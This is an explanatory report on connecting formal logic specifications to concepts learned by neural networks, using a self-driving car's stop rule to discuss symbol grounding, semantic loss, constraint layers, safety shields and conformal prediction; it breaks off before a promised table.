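# Connecting values stated in formal logic to the concepts neural networks learn

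## Rules, symbols and learned concepts

A formal specification states in mathematical logic what a system must or must not do, so that a computer can check whether the system meets it. The checking program takes the specification and mathematical models of the system and its surroundings, and returns either a proof that the system always meets the specification or an example run in which it does not. Chip designers do this routinely, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) note in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*.

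Neural networks fit this routine badly because nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match a set of examples, so its learned concept of a pedestrian exists only as numbers. If a specification contains the word "pedestrian", someone has to connect that word to those numbers, and a proof that uses the word applies to real pedestrians only to the extent that the connection is accurate. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, disagree about how reliable the connection can become.

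### The rule in logic

Take a car with a single rule: if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use this rule as their running example, with dashcam images from a driving dataset called BDD-OIA. It contains three symbols, that is, named items that are either true or false at a given moment: `pedestrian`, `red_light` and `stop`. In logical notation it becomes

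`(pedestrian ∨ red_light) → stop`

The sign ∨ means "or", and it makes the bracket true if there is a pedestrian, a red light, or both. The arrow means "if … then". Rules also use ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The arrow is the sign that surprises newcomers, because an if-then formula is false in exactly one situation: the left side is true and the right side is false. Three symbols have eight combinations of true and false, and the rule forbids three of them, those in which the car keeps going with a pedestrian, a red light or both in front of it. When both symbols on the left are false, the formula is true whatever the car does. (Marconato and colleagues write the rule with a double arrow, ⇔, so that the car stops for a pedestrian or a red light and at no other time.)

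A driving rule has to hold at every moment, which temporal logic expresses with the sign G. Putting G in front of a formula means that the formula is true now and at every later moment, so the full rule is `G((pedestrian ∨ red_light) → stop)`. "Never P" is written `G ¬P`. Most traffic law can be covered with three more signs, X for "at the next moment", F for "at some moment from now on" and U for "until". The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how researchers have used this notation for provisions of the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system for translating Virginia's traffic statutes, which captured the necessary timing in 83.9% of the sections in its evaluation. One section requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has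 passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. Logic can express the "until" and the "unless", but the formula also contains symbols such as `v1_is_emergency` and `officer_directing_traffic`, and logic can't determine whether the figure in the road is an officer.

### From image to action

In the car a neural network has to fill in the truth values. This network is the concept detector (some papers call it a concept extractor or a labelling function). It takes the camera image and outputs, for each symbol, a probability that the symbol is true. The whole chain runs

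`camera image → concept detector → symbols → rule → action`

Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the detector outputs 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. One family of systems adds the probabilities of the combinations in which the rule requires a stop. If the symbols are independent, a red light without a pedestrian has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, both together 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a pedestrian without a red light 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total is 0.92, and the car stops. Other designs first decide whether each symbol is true or false, then apply the rule.

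Formal reasoning begins once a trained network's response to pixels has been converted into symbols. Each later step is logic or arithmetic that a program can check. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also start formal reasoning at this point, because safety requirements concern objects and their relations rather than pixels as such. They want a detector to supply more than a label such as "pedestrian". It should also give its evidence, an uncertainty estimate, the place and time for which the output is valid, and the conditions under which engineers expect it to be reliable. Without this information, later parts of the system would treat an uncertain label as certain.

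A proof that started from the pixels would be better, but nobody knows what it should prove. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. It would have to be a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a person, and anyone who had such a formula could run it in place of the network. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object. This works for some rules, but not for rules about red lights, which do not depend on distance, or for any rule that treats a pedestrian differently from a plastic bag.

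### Why a name does not supply a meaning

In logic, the facts determine whether a predicate is true of an object. In the driving system described in *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026), `IsPedestrian(x)` is true if x is a pedestrian and false otherwise. A car on the road, however, sets `pedestrian` to true when a network's output is high. A symbol's *grounding* is its connection to the things in the world that people mean it to refer to. The term comes from an older debate about minds.

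Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything except through the people who interpret them. A computer manipulates symbols by their shape alone. Harnad compared it to someone who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. A code-breaker with a first language and some experience of the world might manage it, but someone with no first language could not, even with a whole library of Chinese books.

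Harnad's solution was to ground a few elementary symbols in perception and build the rest from those. A neural network would learn the features that distinguish horses from similar things, and would learn to recognise stripes in the same way. "Zebra" could then be defined by combining "horse" and "stripes", and a person who had never seen a zebra could use the definition to recognise one. If the network recognised stripes poorly, it would also recognise zebras poorly. People often confuse the symbol grounding problem with John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room argument, which denies that a computer understands anything by following rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes the two by their targets. Searle's included neural networks, whereas Harnad criticised only purely symbolic AI and hoped that a hybrid of symbols and networks would solve the problem.

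The car is roughly that hybrid, but it often lacks the feedback that Harnad's networks receive. They learn from images "paired with feedback indicating their names", meaning that someone tells the learner which ones are horses. For a car, this would mean marking every pedestrian in every training image, which is expensive. Developers of neuro-symbolic systems therefore usually train the whole chain on the final answers alone, such as stop or go, as Marconato and colleagues report, and the concepts take whatever form produces the correct answers. Harnad adds that even with the feedback, the learned features resolve confusions only "provisionally", for the alternatives the learner has met so far.

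When a network is trained on final answers, the name `pedestrian` in the program has no effect on what it learns. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that programmers would call a routine "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics and suggested using "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone would still be convinced. If `pedestrian` is renamed `G0034` and `red_light` is renamed `G0035`, the car's rule becomes "if G0034 or G0035, stop." Training goes exactly as before, because the names are not among the network's inputs. The rule also treats the two symbols alike, so the network could use G0034 for red lights and G0035 for pedestrians and still give every correct answer. Researchers call this failure a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues suspect that people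 overlook the danger because names and meanings do match in ordinary logic programming.

In 1990, Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning in themselves, and conceded in a footnote that, strictly speaking, this is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. A self-driving car needs less from grounding. Its symbol for a pedestrian has to be true exactly when a pedestrian is present, but the car doesn't have to understand what a pedestrian is.

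### What a guarantee assumes

Any proof about the car comes with conditions attached. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write down the general form for computer-controlled physical systems:

`(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)`

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The first bracket is the part that a computer can prove: a model m, together with design material x such as training data, satisfies an abstract guarantee Ĝ. The last bracket is the part that matters on the road: the real system w in its real environment e satisfies G. In between stands A, the assumptions about how all four fit together (u is the combination of them). If A is false, the first bracket can still be true, but then it is a fact about the model only. A result of this kind is a conditional guarantee, and for the car its assumptions come down to three:

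1. The rule matches what people want.
2. The concept detector's output matches the world.
3. The model of how actions change the world is accurate.

One assumption in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) involves rules, symbols and learned concepts. Let x be the true state of the car and its surroundings, h* a perfect observer, g* a controller that chooses an action from the observer's output, and f the function that gives the next state. The paper assumes that for every x in a safe set R, the next state f(x, g*(h*(x))) is also in R. It follows that a car that starts in R never leaves it. The argument is valid, but it guarantees safety only if R contains only states that people would accept as safe, h* is right about the street, and f is right about what happens when the car brakes on a wet road.

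A formal rule can easily differ from what its writer meant. Taken literally, the rule about pedestrians and red lights stops the car for anyone visible on the pavement, so on a busy street the car would never move. The version in *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* requires the pedestrian to be in an intersection on the vehicle's path. Notation can also introduce errors. *RepV* (2025), a work on checking driving plans, gives one rule as `G pedestrian → X ¬ publish velocity`. By the usual convention, G applies only to the symbol right after it, so the formula means "if there is a pedestrian at every moment from now on, send no velocity command at the next moment". A pedestrian who eventually walks away would not trigger it. The intended rule surely has brackets around the whole implication, but a checking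 program would accept either version. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives a simpler example, a program that must find two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, it returns the trivial answer 1 and 14, and its proof of correctness is still valid.

Smith's main concern was the relation between model and world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would probably not have exposed the problem, because such a proof compares a program with a specification, and engineers write both in terms of the same model. If they leave the moon out of the model, the proof won't account for it either. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

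A single misread image can do the same to the car. At dusk a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb, and the detector outputs 0.03 for a pedestrian and 0.01 for a red light, so both symbols are false. That makes the left side of the rule false, and the formula is then true whatever the car does. The car drives on and hits her. The proof is still valid, because the car has stopped every time one of the two symbols was true, and an investigator checking the log of symbols against the rule would find no violation.

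The missing step becomes visible when the engineers' single symbol is split into two. Let `pedestrian_world` be true when a person is in front of the car, and `pedestrian_detected` be true when the detector's output amounts to "yes". The proof establishes `G(pedestrian_detected → stop)`, but people want `G(pedestrian_world → stop)`. Getting from the first to the second requires another premise, `G(pedestrian_world → pedestrian_detected)`, which means that the detector never misses anyone. This premise can't be derived from the rule. It doesn't exclude false alarms, but a false alarm, such as a statue classified as a person, only causes a needless stop and doesn't violate the rule. For a rule that requires the car to move off when the way is clear, false alarms are the errors that matter. The rule therefore determines which errors a detector must avoid and how reliably it must avoid them.

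The word `stop` also has a grounding. If the detector is right but the car brakes on black ice, the command is "stop" but the car keeps moving, so the assumption about actions fails.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) argues that guarantees about a neuro-symbolic model apply to the user's requirement only if the specification captures that requirement faithfully and the model's computations respect the specified meaning of the symbols. Otherwise the model "may provably satisfy a formal specification while failing to deliver" what the user intended. According to the paper, the guarantees of shields, which are components that block unsafe actions, similarly depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

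Researchers do not always state these conditions. Li and colleagues found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27%. Only 8.5% of the assumptions concerned sensing and perception, compared with 53.8% for modelling. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share for safety guarantees than for performance or feasibility guarantees. Part of the gap may be justified, since a proof about a controller that receives exact positions does not need assumptions about cameras. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that authors often leave the link between perception and safety implicit.

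Researchers disagree mainly over the assumption about the detector, and they hold five main views on how to handle it. Some think rules can teach a network its concepts. Others would measure the detector's errors and include them in the guarantee. A third group would let another trained network define the concept, and a fourth would apply rules to concepts found inside a network. The most cautious would restrict rules to what software can check directly. Which view is right depends on three disputed questions: whether rules and correct answers determine what a symbol means, whether measured error rates hold once the system is in use, and whether words such as "harm" and "fair" have formal definitions.

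## First view: rules can teach a network its concepts

A log of when a careful driver stopped costs almost nothing, while labels for pedestrians and red lights are expensive. On the first view, a rule can let the log replace those labels. If the network can get from the pixels to "stop" only through the symbols `pedestrian` and `red_light`, and the rule fixes how those symbols lead to "stop", then the log also contains information about pedestrians and red lights, and training can extract it.

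### The advocates' case

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *DeepProbLog* (2018). They supplied the rule for addition and trained a system on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. A sum of 0 can come only from two zeros. Once the system recognises zeros, it can pick out the one in any pair that sums to 1, and so on up to nine. The system learned to read digits this way, and it learned faster and more accurately than a conventional network that went directly from the two images to one of the 19 possible sums. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers, which the conventional network could not.

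Rules can also help a network learn from few labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, trained a network on 100 labelled digits and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones, adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The rule pushed the network towards a single answer for every unlabelled image, and accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images were labelled, accuracy was just over 99.3% with or without the rule, as one would expect if the rule had been making up for missing labels.

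The second attraction is that rules can constrain a network's outputs. Networks without rules make crude mistakes. In *PiShield*, Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) show a road-scene detector that placed one pedestrian on the left and right pavements at once, and another that classified a person as both a pedestrian and a cyclist. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) argue that building sound reasoning into learned components puts verifiable constraints on their outputs, and that safety-critical uses need this.

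Advocates also value the named symbols. If the car stops because `red_light` is true, an engineer can see that, correct the symbol if it is wrong, and perhaps retrain the network on the correction, as Marra and colleagues suggest. Marconato and colleagues add that engineers can reuse the trained detector in another system with different rules. Both benefits depend on the symbols meaning what their names suggest.

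### A penalty during training

The simplest way to use a rule is to penalise the network for breaking it. Xu and colleagues call their penalty the semantic loss. To compute it, one lists every combination of true and false that satisfies the rule, works out the probability of each from the network's outputs, treating them as independent, and adds these up. The sum is the probability that the rule holds, and the loss is its negative logarithm. A network certain to obey the rule has a loss of zero. Training then minimises

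`existing loss + w × semantic loss`

where the weight w sets how much the rule counts against everything else the network has to get right.

The driving rule is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the driver stopped, and the detector outputs 0.3 for a pedestrian and 0.6 for a red light. The calculation needs the double-arrow version of the rule. With the single arrow, "stop" satisfies the formula whatever the detector outputs, so the loss would be zero and the network would learn nothing from this image. With the double arrow, at least one of the two symbols has to be true:

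`P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.6) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72`

`loss = −ln 0.72 ≈ 0.33`

The gradient measures how strongly each output affects the result. A small increase in the pedestrian output raises P(stop) by 0.4 times the increase, because 0.4 is the chance that there is no red light, in which case the pedestrian makes the difference. A small increase in the red-light output raises P(stop) by 0.7 times the increase. The slopes of the loss are steeper, about 0.56 and 0.97, but have the same ratio. Training therefore pushes harder on "red light", even if the image shows a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light, because the image enters the calculation only through the two outputs.

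The imbalance also grows in favour of whichever symbol was ahead. If one training step moves each output by a tenth of its gradient, the outputs become about 0.36 and 0.70, the loss falls to 0.22, and the gradient becomes 0.30 towards "pedestrian" and 0.64 towards "red light".

That example covers a single image, but the network uses the same parameters for every image. When the driver kept going, the rule requires both symbols to be false, and the loss becomes −ln 0.7 − ln 0.4. Two hand labels, "no pedestrian" and "no red light", would give the same loss. Images where the driver kept going therefore teach the network as much as full labels would, and they should stop the detector from treating empty roads as red lights. Images where the driver stopped show only that at least one symbol is true. The rule treats the two symbols alike, so it can't determine which is true, and the network can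 still learn a reasoning shortcut.

Another family of penalties uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues' *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), every symbol has a truth value between 0 and 1, and arithmetic replaces the logical signs:

- ¬a becomes 1 − a
- a ∧ b becomes ab
- a ∨ b becomes a + b − ab
- a → b becomes 1 − a + ab

For the driving image, "pedestrian or red light" has the truth value 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.72, the same number as before. But the two methods don't agree on every formula. `pedestrian ∨ pedestrian` is equivalent to `pedestrian`, and the semantic loss gives both a probability of 0.3, but the fuzzy operators give the longer formula 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51. The fuzzy penalty therefore depends on how the rule is written. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried two fuzzy encodings of "exactly one digit".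 One was always 1 and the other differed from 1 by less than 0.01, so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

Fuzzy logic has the advantage of not requiring anyone to enumerate combinations, and it extends easily to rules about all objects of a kind. It treats "for all" as a type of average that gives extra weight to exceptions, and an engineer can choose how much weight by setting an exponent. If a rule is fully true of nine images and false of the tenth, the plain average is 0.9. An exponent of 2, which squares the errors, gives 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68, and an exponent of 10 gives about 0.21.

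Badreddine and colleagues use "grounding" for the function that turns an image into a symbol's truth value. In their sense, a network trained for `pedestrian` grounds the symbol even if it responds to red lights, though that would be a bad grounding. Elsewhere in the literature, and in this report, "grounding" means the connection between the symbol and actual pedestrians.

### Reasoning with the detector's probabilities

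After training with a semantic loss, engineers can throw the rule away, because the network itself outputs "stop" or "go". DeepProbLog keeps the rule in use. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities. To find the probability of "stop", the program

1. collects the rules and facts that "stop" depends on, running the network on the image wherever a fact needs it;
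2. rewrites them as a single logical formula;
3. compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications;
4. feeds the network's outputs into the circuit and reads off the result.

Since the circuit contains only sums and products, the program can also run through it in reverse to find how each of the network's outputs affected the answer, and pass these gradients back to the network. For the driving image, the result is again 0.72 and the loss and gradient are the same, but the car's decisions now always come from its symbols, so an engineer can trace them. Marra and colleagues note that decisions can't be traced this way in a network trained with a penalty, and that even where a trace exists, it does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

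Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate the training with a game structured almost like the driving rule. A player flips two coins, draws a ball, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin lands heads. The network receives pictures of the coins, and its only training label is whether the player won. In their example, it gives the first coin a 0.9 chance of heads and the second 0.2, and the probability of a win is 0.96. The gradient towards heads is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second, so it is eight times as strong for the coin that already had the higher probability of heads.

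A training signal of this kind can still produce correct concepts. After training on 256 rounds of a more elaborate game with one coin and two urns, the system predicted all 64 test rounds correctly, and its networks classified the coins and colours correctly. This is good evidence for the first view, but the case was easy because the colours were nearly pure and because heads and red had different roles in the game's rules, unlike pedestrians and red lights in the driving rule.

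The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each additional true-or-false symbol doubles the number of combinations, so twenty symbols have over a million. Compiling the formula into a circuit often shrinks the problem, but some formulas produce circuits too large to store. Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space*, prune the combinations instead. They assume that inputs with similar internal representations probably have the same label, and discard combinations that conflict with this. Over 16 benchmarks, the method improved two existing systems, Scallop and Dolphin, by up to 48% and 53%. The improvement comes from similarities between inputs, which is information the rule doesn't contain.

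### Layers that make violations impossible

A penalty is a *soft constraint*. The network can break the rule if doing so reduces the rest of its loss by enough, and a network that never broke the rule in training may still break it on a new image. With a *hard constraint*, the architecture excludes every output that violates the rule.

PiShield enforces hard constraints by adding a layer after a network's last one. This layer takes the network's outputs and a file of requirements, and returns outputs corrected to satisfy every requirement. Engineers can include the layer during training or add it to a trained network. On a road-video dataset with 243 logical requirements, Stoian and colleagues report that training with the layer raised the detection score slightly, from 0.288 to 0.303 out of a maximum of 1.

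Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, work with probabilities over whole combinations. They multiply the probability of each combination by 1 if it satisfies the rule and by 0 if it does not, then rescale the remainder so that it adds up to 1:

`p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)`

Here q is the network's probability for the combination y given the image x, c is the 0-or-1 check, and Z is the total probability of the combinations that pass the check. Suppose the network has a third output, for `stop`, of 0.2, while the pedestrian and red-light outputs remain at 0.3 and 0.6. The calculation below uses the single-arrow rule and treats the outputs as independent for simplicity, though the method does not require this.

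| Action | Pedestrian | Red light | Before the layer | Check | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | no | no | 0.224 | 1 | 0.528 |
| go | no | yes | 0.336 | 0 | 0 |
| go | yes | no | 0.096 | 0 | 0 |
| go | yes | yes | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | no | no | 0.056 | 1 | 0.132 |
| stop | no | yes | 0.084 | 1 | 0.198 |
| stop | yes | no | 0.024 | 1 | 0.057 |
| stop | yes | yes | 0.036 | 1 | 0.085 |

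Before the layer is applied, the most probable combination is driving on at a red light, which the rule forbids. Afterwards, it is driving on along an empty road. The layer removes the contradiction by changing the prediction that there is a red light, instead of the prediction that the car drives on. The logic allows this because "if red light, then stop" is equivalent to "if not stop, then no red light".

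*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026), the newest of these layers, makes the choice explicit by going through the symbols in an order that the user specifies. At each symbol, the layer selects the highest-scoring value that is compatible with those already fixed. With the order `pedestrian`, `red_light`, `stop`, the numbers above give no pedestrian, a red light, and therefore a stop. With `stop` first, the layer fixes "go", because the output for `stop` is only 0.2, and then has to set both other symbols to false. Both results satisfy the rule, so an engineer who wants perception to determine the action has to put the perception symbols first, or compute the action from them as DeepProbLog does.

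### Obeying the rule and getting the answer right

Two studies directly compare what soft and hard constraints achieve. Ahmed and colleagues tested them on route-finding, where a valid output is an unbroken path and a correct one is the best path. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, used synthetic data generated from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations they can have. In their example, artists can influence other artists, but a record label can't. Each cell gives the percentage of outputs that obeyed the rules, then the percentage that were entirely correct.

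| Task | Source | Plain network | With semantic loss | With semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path on a 4×4 grid | Ahmed and colleagues | 7.0 / 5.6 | 75.2 / 28.5 | 100 / 37.6 |
| Cheapest route on a Warcraft map | Ahmed and colleagues | 56.9 / 55.0 | 61.2 / 59.4 | 100 / 78.2 |
| Classification under an ontology | Lazzari and colleagues | 29.1 / 13.4 | 97.8–99.3 / 13.2–13.6 | 100 / 21.9 |

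In the last row, the penalty more than tripled the share of outputs that followed the rules but did not change the share that were correct. The network had learned to make mistakes that the rules permit. DeepProbLog did even worse on the same task, with 100% of its outputs consistent and 3.0% correct. In every row the hard layer also produced the most correct answers, which counts in favour of the first view, because a system that cannot assign probability to impossible answers has more left for the right one. However, the hard layer improved correctness far less than it improved consistency with the rules.

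Konathala and colleagues report the same pattern at a larger scale. On 30×30 Warcraft maps, CASPER produced a valid path every time, while approximate methods did so in under 7% of cases and exact methods ran out of time. In Sudoku, a board can follow every rule and still be the solution to a different puzzle. CASPER solved 66% of boards correctly, against 25% for the strongest scalable competitor without the layer.

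Soft constraints are sometimes better than hard ones because, as Lazzari and colleagues point out, they tolerate imprecise knowledge. Suppose the rule is that a car must stop at a red light, but a police officer is waving traffic through. A network with a soft constraint could learn this exception from examples. A hard layer with the same rule would keep the car stopped however many examples the network had seen.

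### What a hard layer guarantees

The guarantee takes one line. If K is the rule and y(x) the set of symbols that the system outputs for an input x, then

`for every input x: y(x) ⊨ K`

This guarantee holds for every image, including images unlike anything in the training data, however well or badly the network was trained. Few other claims about neural networks are as strong. But every symbol in it stands for an output, and K relates these symbols only to one another. For the woman in the dark coat, the outputs "no pedestrian, no red light, go" satisfy the rule, so the layer doesn't change them.

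Inconsistent outputs can reveal an error. If a detector places one pedestrian on both pavements, and the rule against this is correct, then at least one of the two reports is false, and the layer is right to change something. Its only basis for choosing which report to change is the symbols' scores, with higher scores favoured. When the reports are consistent, the layer corrects nothing, even if all of them are false. In PiShield's own example, four requirements state that a traffic light must be red, yellow or green and can't be two of these at once. Each requirement applies only if there is a traffic light, so an output of "no traffic light" satisfies all four even when a light is present.

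*CAffNet* (2026) builds linear constraints into a network's architecture, but its guarantee applies only where all the specified constraints can hold at once. It also does not establish whether the list of constraints is complete.

In practice, an extra sensor may help more than an extra rule when a network fails to recognise something. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that applies physical and traffic rules to a trained driving system's throttle, brake and steering commands. In tests on unusual scenes, it reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The camera network did not recognise some of the obstacles, but the guard caught them because it also received radar data, which can show that something is in the way without classifying it. The guard "acts only on what perception reports", so it cannot catch an obstacle that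 both sensors miss.

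## Second view: concept errors can be measured and included in the guarantee

Advocates of the second view think a safety guarantee can be based on measured error rates. A formal rule can't be used to tell when a detector has missed a pedestrian, but testing the detector on labelled images can show how often this happens. Engineers have long built reliable machines with sensors that are sometimes wrong, by measuring the errors and leaving a margin for them. If a detector's error rate has a known upper bound, a proof can use that bound as a premise to derive a probability that the system stays safe.

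The approach needs the labels that advocates of the first view hoped to avoid, because nobody can count a detector's errors without knowing the right answers. Most of the studies below get the labels from a simulator, which records the true position of every object.

### Shields

Much of this work uses a shield, a component between a controller and the machine it controls. The controller is usually a neural network trained by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), and people can't tell from its parameters what it will do in a given situation. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) describes two arrangements. A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the controller choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. In both cases, the shield should enforce the specification at all times and interfere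 as little as possible.

To tell safe actions from unsafe ones, a shield needs a model of how actions change the world. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of each next state for every combination of the two. For the car, one state might be "20 metres from the crossing, 30 km/h, pedestrian on the crossing". Engineers mark some states as unsafe, such as those in which the car has hit someone. A program then computes a risk σ(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the near future if the controller takes action a now and the safest available actions after that. The shield allows the actions whose risk is at most a threshold λ:

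`Δ(s) = { a : σ(s, a) ≤ λ }`

Suppose the risk in the state above is 0.001 for braking, 0.04 for coasting and 0.6 for accelerating. With λ = 0.05 the shield allows braking and coasting, and with λ = 0.01 it allows only braking.

### What the threshold implies for a whole run

The threshold limits the risk of a single decision, and a car makes many. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove what it implies for a run of n steps:

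`probability of reaching an unsafe state ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^n`

They assume that the shield always receives the true state, that the run starts in a state with at least one allowed action, and that it never reaches a *stuck* state, meaning a safe state in which the shield allows nothing. The proof uses the fact that an allowed action leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most λ. If it doesn't, the system is in a safe state, which by assumption also has an allowed action, so the same bound applies to the next step. The system therefore stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − λ)^n.

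Over 30 steps, a threshold of λ = 0.1 gives a bound on the total risk of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. With λ = 0.01 the bound is 26%, and with λ = 0.001 it is 3%. If the car makes two decisions a second, 30 steps take 15 seconds. Keeping the total risk over that time below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.0003.

Scarbro and colleagues also construct a system that reaches this bound, so no proof could give a better general one. The system has one safe state and one unsafe state. The controller could stay safe for ever, but it can also take an action that leads to the unsafe state with probability λ. The shield always allows this action because the controller could avoid any further risk afterwards. A controller that takes it at every step has exactly the risk in the formula. Looking further ahead doesn't reduce this risk, so the bound doesn't depend on the length of the lookahead.

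Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state. This always allows at least one action, but in some states even the safest action is very likely to end badly, so the comparison can't guarantee a bound on the risk over a whole run. A fixed threshold gives such a bound but creates stuck states, where no action is allowed. Designers have to decide separately what a car should do in a stuck state. It might stop, take another picture or hand over to a person, but none of these is safe everywhere.

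All of this assumes that the shield receives the true state. In practice, it looks up its allowed actions under the state the detector reports. When the detector misses the woman in the dark coat, the shield looks up "crossing clear" and allows the car to accelerate, based on a risk that is correct for an empty crossing but not for this one.

### Weighting actions by the detector's probabilities

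One response is to give the shield the detector's probabilities instead of its best guess. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply the probability that the controller will choose an action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

`π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)`

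Here π is the controller's original policy, π⁺ is the shielded policy, and P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy in state s. A program in ProbLog, the language that DeepProbLog extends, computes the safety probabilities from the detector's outputs and a few rules.

In their driving example, the detector outputs 0.8 for an obstacle in front, and a rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards one. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Without the shield, the controller would accelerate with probability 0.5. If we simplify by assuming that all its other actions are completely safe, the policy's average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64, and the shield reduces the probability of accelerating to 0.14 / 0.64, or 0.22.

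So the car still accelerates about one time in five with an obstacle probably in front of it. A conventional shield would round 0.8 up to 1 and block the action, but it would also round 0.4 down to 0 and ignore that obstacle. Yang and colleagues found that this rounding makes controllers less safe. They trained controllers in three simple games, using detectors that were more than 99% accurate. Controllers with the probabilistic shield broke the safety rules 51.3% less often than those without a shield, and 24.5% less often than those with a shield that rounds. Part of the gain probably comes from training, because their method also adds a penalty for unsafe policies, a version of the semantic loss from the previous section.

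In one of the games, a car race, the model of actions was wrong, and the rounding shield *increased* violations by 18% compared with no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors measured where the grass was but not how fast the car was sliding towards it.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. Safety here means P(safe), which the program computes from the detector's outputs. If the detector outputs 0.03 for the woman in the dark coat, accelerating counts as 97.3% safe, and the shield lowers its probability only from 0.50 to 0.49, which satisfies the theorem but barely protects her. If the detector reported an obstacle on the wrong side of the car, the shield could even make the dangerous action more likely without contradicting the theorem. The result applies to actual safety on the road only if the detector's outputs are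 calibrated, so that an obstacle is present in about 80% of the cases where the detector outputs 0.8.

Looking further ahead improved safety in one of the games, but it required much more computation. Increasing the lookahead from one step to four raised the number of sensor readings the program needed from 4 to 40 and the circuit size from 116 to 373,676. A single evaluation with four steps took 27 seconds.

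### Conformal prediction and conformal shields

A detector's probabilities come with no guarantee. A method called conformal prediction can use them to replace the single best guess with a set of possible states, which is guaranteed to contain the true state at a rate the engineer chooses, such as 95%. This rate is called the coverage.

The simplest version needs only a trained detector and some labelled images it was not trained on. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration images. The detector gives a probability to the *true* state of each one, and for 95% coverage the cut-off is the fifth-lowest of these 99 probabilities. For a new image, the predicted set consists of every state to which the detector gives at least that probability.

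The guarantee follows by counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the probability the detector assigns to the image's true state is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the sorted list. The set leaves out the true state only if that probability falls in one of the lowest five places, which happens 5% of the time. A poor detector gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets.

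Scarbro and colleagues build a shield on these sets. It allows an action only if the ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set. Their test case is an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway, with five possible positions across the taxiway and three headings, giving 15 states. At each step the aircraft can go straight, left or right. Suppose the detector rules out every position except the far left but leaves the heading uncertain. The table uses the study's model of the taxiway, except that it assumes the aircraft carries out every command exactly.

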